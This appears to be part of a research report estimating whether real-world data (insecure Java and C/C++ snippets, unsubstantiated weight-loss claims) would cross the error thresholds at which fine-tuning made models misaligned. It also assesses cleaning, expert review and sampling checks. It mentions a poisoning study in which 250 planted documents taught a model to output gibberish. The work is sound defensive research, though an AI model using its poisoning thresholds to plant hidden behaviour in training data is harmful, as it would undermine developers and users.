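### Three imagined training sets

#### Java security answers

If a developer fine-tuned a model on Stack Overflow answers like the ones Chen and colleagues checked, about 45% of the answers would contain insecure code. This is well below the 75% at which Wang's team saw mild misalignment on ordinary questions.

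The effect on the model's own coding would probably be modest but noticeable. In Ouyang's experiment, 5% of answers were bad when 25% of the code examples were wrong, and 10% were bad when half were wrong. Linear interpolation gives about 9% bad answers when 45% of the examples are wrong, roughly double the rate for unmodified GPT-4o. If the developer used only answers about SSL/TLS, 70% of which were insecure, interpolation would give about 25% bad answers, and the share of wrong examples would be close to the 75% threshold.

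The 45% of Java answers that are insecure is also far above the 5% that caused misalignment on code-like prompts, but that experiment is a poor match because all its code was insecure, whereas more than half the Java code is secure. If the developer mixed 1,000 Java answers with 5,000 conversations, 450 examples (7.5%) would be insecure, but secure code would still outnumber insecure code. Neither team tested such a mixture.

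The developer's choice of which answers to keep can more than halve the error rate. Chen and colleagues inspected 3,562 answers, of which 2,133 were unrelated to security. Keeping those too would lower the insecure share from 45% to 18% without changing the number of insecure answers.

The insecure answers also vary in severity. The researchers' list of bad practices includes accepting any server's certificate. It also includes 1,024-bit RSA keys and requests for TLS without a version number, which are weaker than they should be but harder to exploit. If half the insecure answers had a flaw as serious as those in the experiments, the relevant share would be about 23%. At that level, Ouyang's models wrote code almost as well as the original model.

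Even the 75% threshold may not apply to code written by people, because the vulnerable functions that Wang and colleagues took from real projects caused almost no misalignment in models that remained coherent.

#### General C and C++ snippets

A general set of C and C++ snippets would have far fewer known faults. *Does Collaborative Editing Help Mitigate Security Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Shared IoT Code Examples?* (2022) reports that the researchers who first ran Cppcheck on Stack Overflow judged 85 of 100 findings accurate. They had already discarded 129,395 of the 154,198 initial findings because they were only syntax errors.

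If 85% precision also holds for the newer snippets, the minimum error rates are

- 3.2% × 0.85 ≈ 2.7% of all snippets
- 7.8% × 0.85 ≈ 6.6% of the snippets that Cppcheck could read.

Both rates are well below the levels that made models much worse at coding or caused misalignment on ordinary questions. But the 5% level for code-like prompts falls between the two rates, so whether the set exceeds it depends on the choice of denominator. The developer would get the higher rate if they kept only complete code that Cppcheck can read, even though dropping fragments may look like an improvement.

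Undetected faults could also mean that the set's true error rate is high enough to cause harm. If Cppcheck found only half of the faulty snippets, the two rates would double to about 5.5% and 13%.

But some of the confirmed faults may be less serious than those in the experiments, which would lower the comparable rates. In the replication by Jallow and Bugiel, about a quarter of the weaknesses in the six most common categories came from relying on undefined behavior, where the language's rules don't specify what the program will do. Such code may work on one computer and crash on another, and an attacker can't necessarily exploit it. If only a quarter of the confirmed faults were as serious as those in the experiments, the minimum rates would be 0.7% and 1.7%, below every share of faulty examples tested in the insecure-code experiments.

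The model could still learn to write the milder faults, as the one in *Quality In, Quality Out* did.

#### Weight-loss pages

For weight-loss pages, the result depends mostly on how the developer divides the text. Take the rates of unsubstantiated claims from the two studies that Fappa and Micheli reviewed, and assume that each site is one page with 40 claims and that errors are independent. The developer could use the pages in at least three ways:

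| Unit | English-language pages | Spanish-language pages |
|---|---|---|
| Whole page as one training answer | 54% | 94% |
| Answer based on five claims from the page | 9% | 30% |
| Single claim | 2% | 7% |

The middle row uses the formula 1 − (1 − P)^(5/40). If a single flawed claim makes an answer wrong and each answer is a whole page, both sets would exceed the 25% at which subtle health errors caused misalignment. With shorter answers, only the Spanish-language set would exceed it, and with single claims neither would. The pages are the same in all three cases, so the whole-page percentages are the least informative about how much bad advice the model sees.

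If only a third of the unsubstantiated claims were false, the rates for five-claim answers would fall to about 3% and 10%. The health-advice experiments used wrong and often dangerous answers, so a mild exaggeration about green tea should count for less than advice to stop taking insulin.

Developers could lower the rates further by choosing sites carefully. *Uncovering the Top Nonadvertising Weight Loss Websites on Google* reports that the five sites appearing most often in search results had fact-checked or evidence-based articles by health professionals. Personal pages, nutrition sites and exercise sites mostly lacked such checks. A corpus with many pages from the top five could therefore be more accurate than one with a page from every site.

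The training method also matters. Continued pretraining would use the pages as written, and 2% to 7% of their claims would be unsubstantiated. If another model turned the pages into questions and answers, the errors would look more like the model-written examples that caused misalignment in Vetter's experiment. Even with a low overall error rate, a popular diet myth could also do harm if most pages on the subject repeat it.

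### What survives cleaning

#### Model judges

Language models can separate deliberately bad advice from good advice almost perfectly. Paulo and colleagues mixed the two in equal amounts and used WildGuard, a model that detects harmful text, to rank the examples. It scored 0.9998, where 1 means it rated every bad example as more harmful than every good one. Real mistakes are harder to spot because the people who made them were trying to be right.

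Even if a method ranks bad examples well, many will remain if the developer deletes too little. If half the advice is bad, deleting the worst 20% of the set still leaves (50 − 20) / 80 = 37.5% bad examples. The researchers' measure of influence on misalignment was worse at recognizing bad advice, with a score of 0.9171, but they report that filtering with it worked better, so removing the most errors is not the same as removing the most harm.

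For a judge that deletes everything it flags, the remaining error rate is

e × (1 − sensitivity) / [e × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − e) × specificity],

where e is the error rate before cleaning. If a model judged Java security as accurately as GPT-5.4 judged the review items, it would reduce the insecure share from 45% to about 10%. In the earlier example with a 5.9% error rate, cleaning would leave about 0.7%, but 47 of every 100 deleted items would be sound.

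In *Quality In, Quality Out*, using static analyzers to remove flagged functions from the training data cut the flagged share of a model's output by 63%, but the number of security problems by only about 44%.

#### Expert review

Published counts from expert reviews show how much the reviewers changed, but not what share of the errors they removed. In the SafeMed-R1 project, for instance, physicians removed 3% of the items and revised 16%. The finished set could be free of errors, but if the physicians found only half the errors, it still contains as many as they found. A second group of experts could estimate how many errors remain by checking a random sample of approved items without knowing what the first group had decided.

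Since expert time is limited, Wang and colleagues suggest that developers give priority to checking data used near the end of training.

#### Newer versions

Replacing old files with newer versions can correct millions of known faults in repository code. Jahanshahi and Mockus estimate that about 101 million file versions in The Stack v2 have a newer version. Bug fixes account for 17.31% of those updates, or roughly 17 million files.

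This would remove most of the faults that their method can detect, because the method finds a fault only when a newer version fixes it. Some would remain, since a fix may fail or introduce a new bug, and the next version may need a later fix. The approach also can't remove faults from the 58% of file versions that nobody ever changed.

The smaller, deduplicated version of the collection has about half the full version's rate of known faults. But only 26% of the smaller version's files appear in the full version's file list, so the difference in rates doesn't measure the effect of removing duplicates.

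Using the latest version of every Stack Overflow snippet would barely change the error rate. Users fixed only 1.3% of the insecure Java snippets that Jallow and Bugiel traced from the older collection, and revisions made few of the flagged C and C++ snippets safer.

### How many examples to check

A developer can check a cleaned set by reviewing a random sample of n examples. If reviewers find no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is because the chance of finding no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ when the true rate is p, and this chance is 5% when p is about 3/n.

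To show that the error rate is below 25%, reviewers need to check about 12 samples and find no errors. They need 60 error-free samples to show it is below 5%, and 300 for 1%. If they find one error in n samples, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 4.7/n, and with two errors it is about 6.3/n.

The rule of three holds only if reviewers catch every error. If they catch only 70%, the upper limit on the error rate after a sample with no detected errors is 3/(0.7n), so showing that the rate is below 5% takes about 86 samples instead of 60. The sampled unit must also match the intended use, so reviewers should sample answers for fine-tuning data and passages of equal length for continued pretraining.

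Finding no errors in a sample of the whole dataset is weak evidence about any one topic. To show that less than 5% of the SSL/TLS answers are insecure, the developer needs to sample 60 of those answers and find no insecure ones.

Random checks are impractical for finding text that an attacker has planted. The 250 documents that taught a model to produce gibberish made up 0.00016% of its training text. To rule out a share that small, reviewers would have to read almost 1.9 million passages without finding a bad one.
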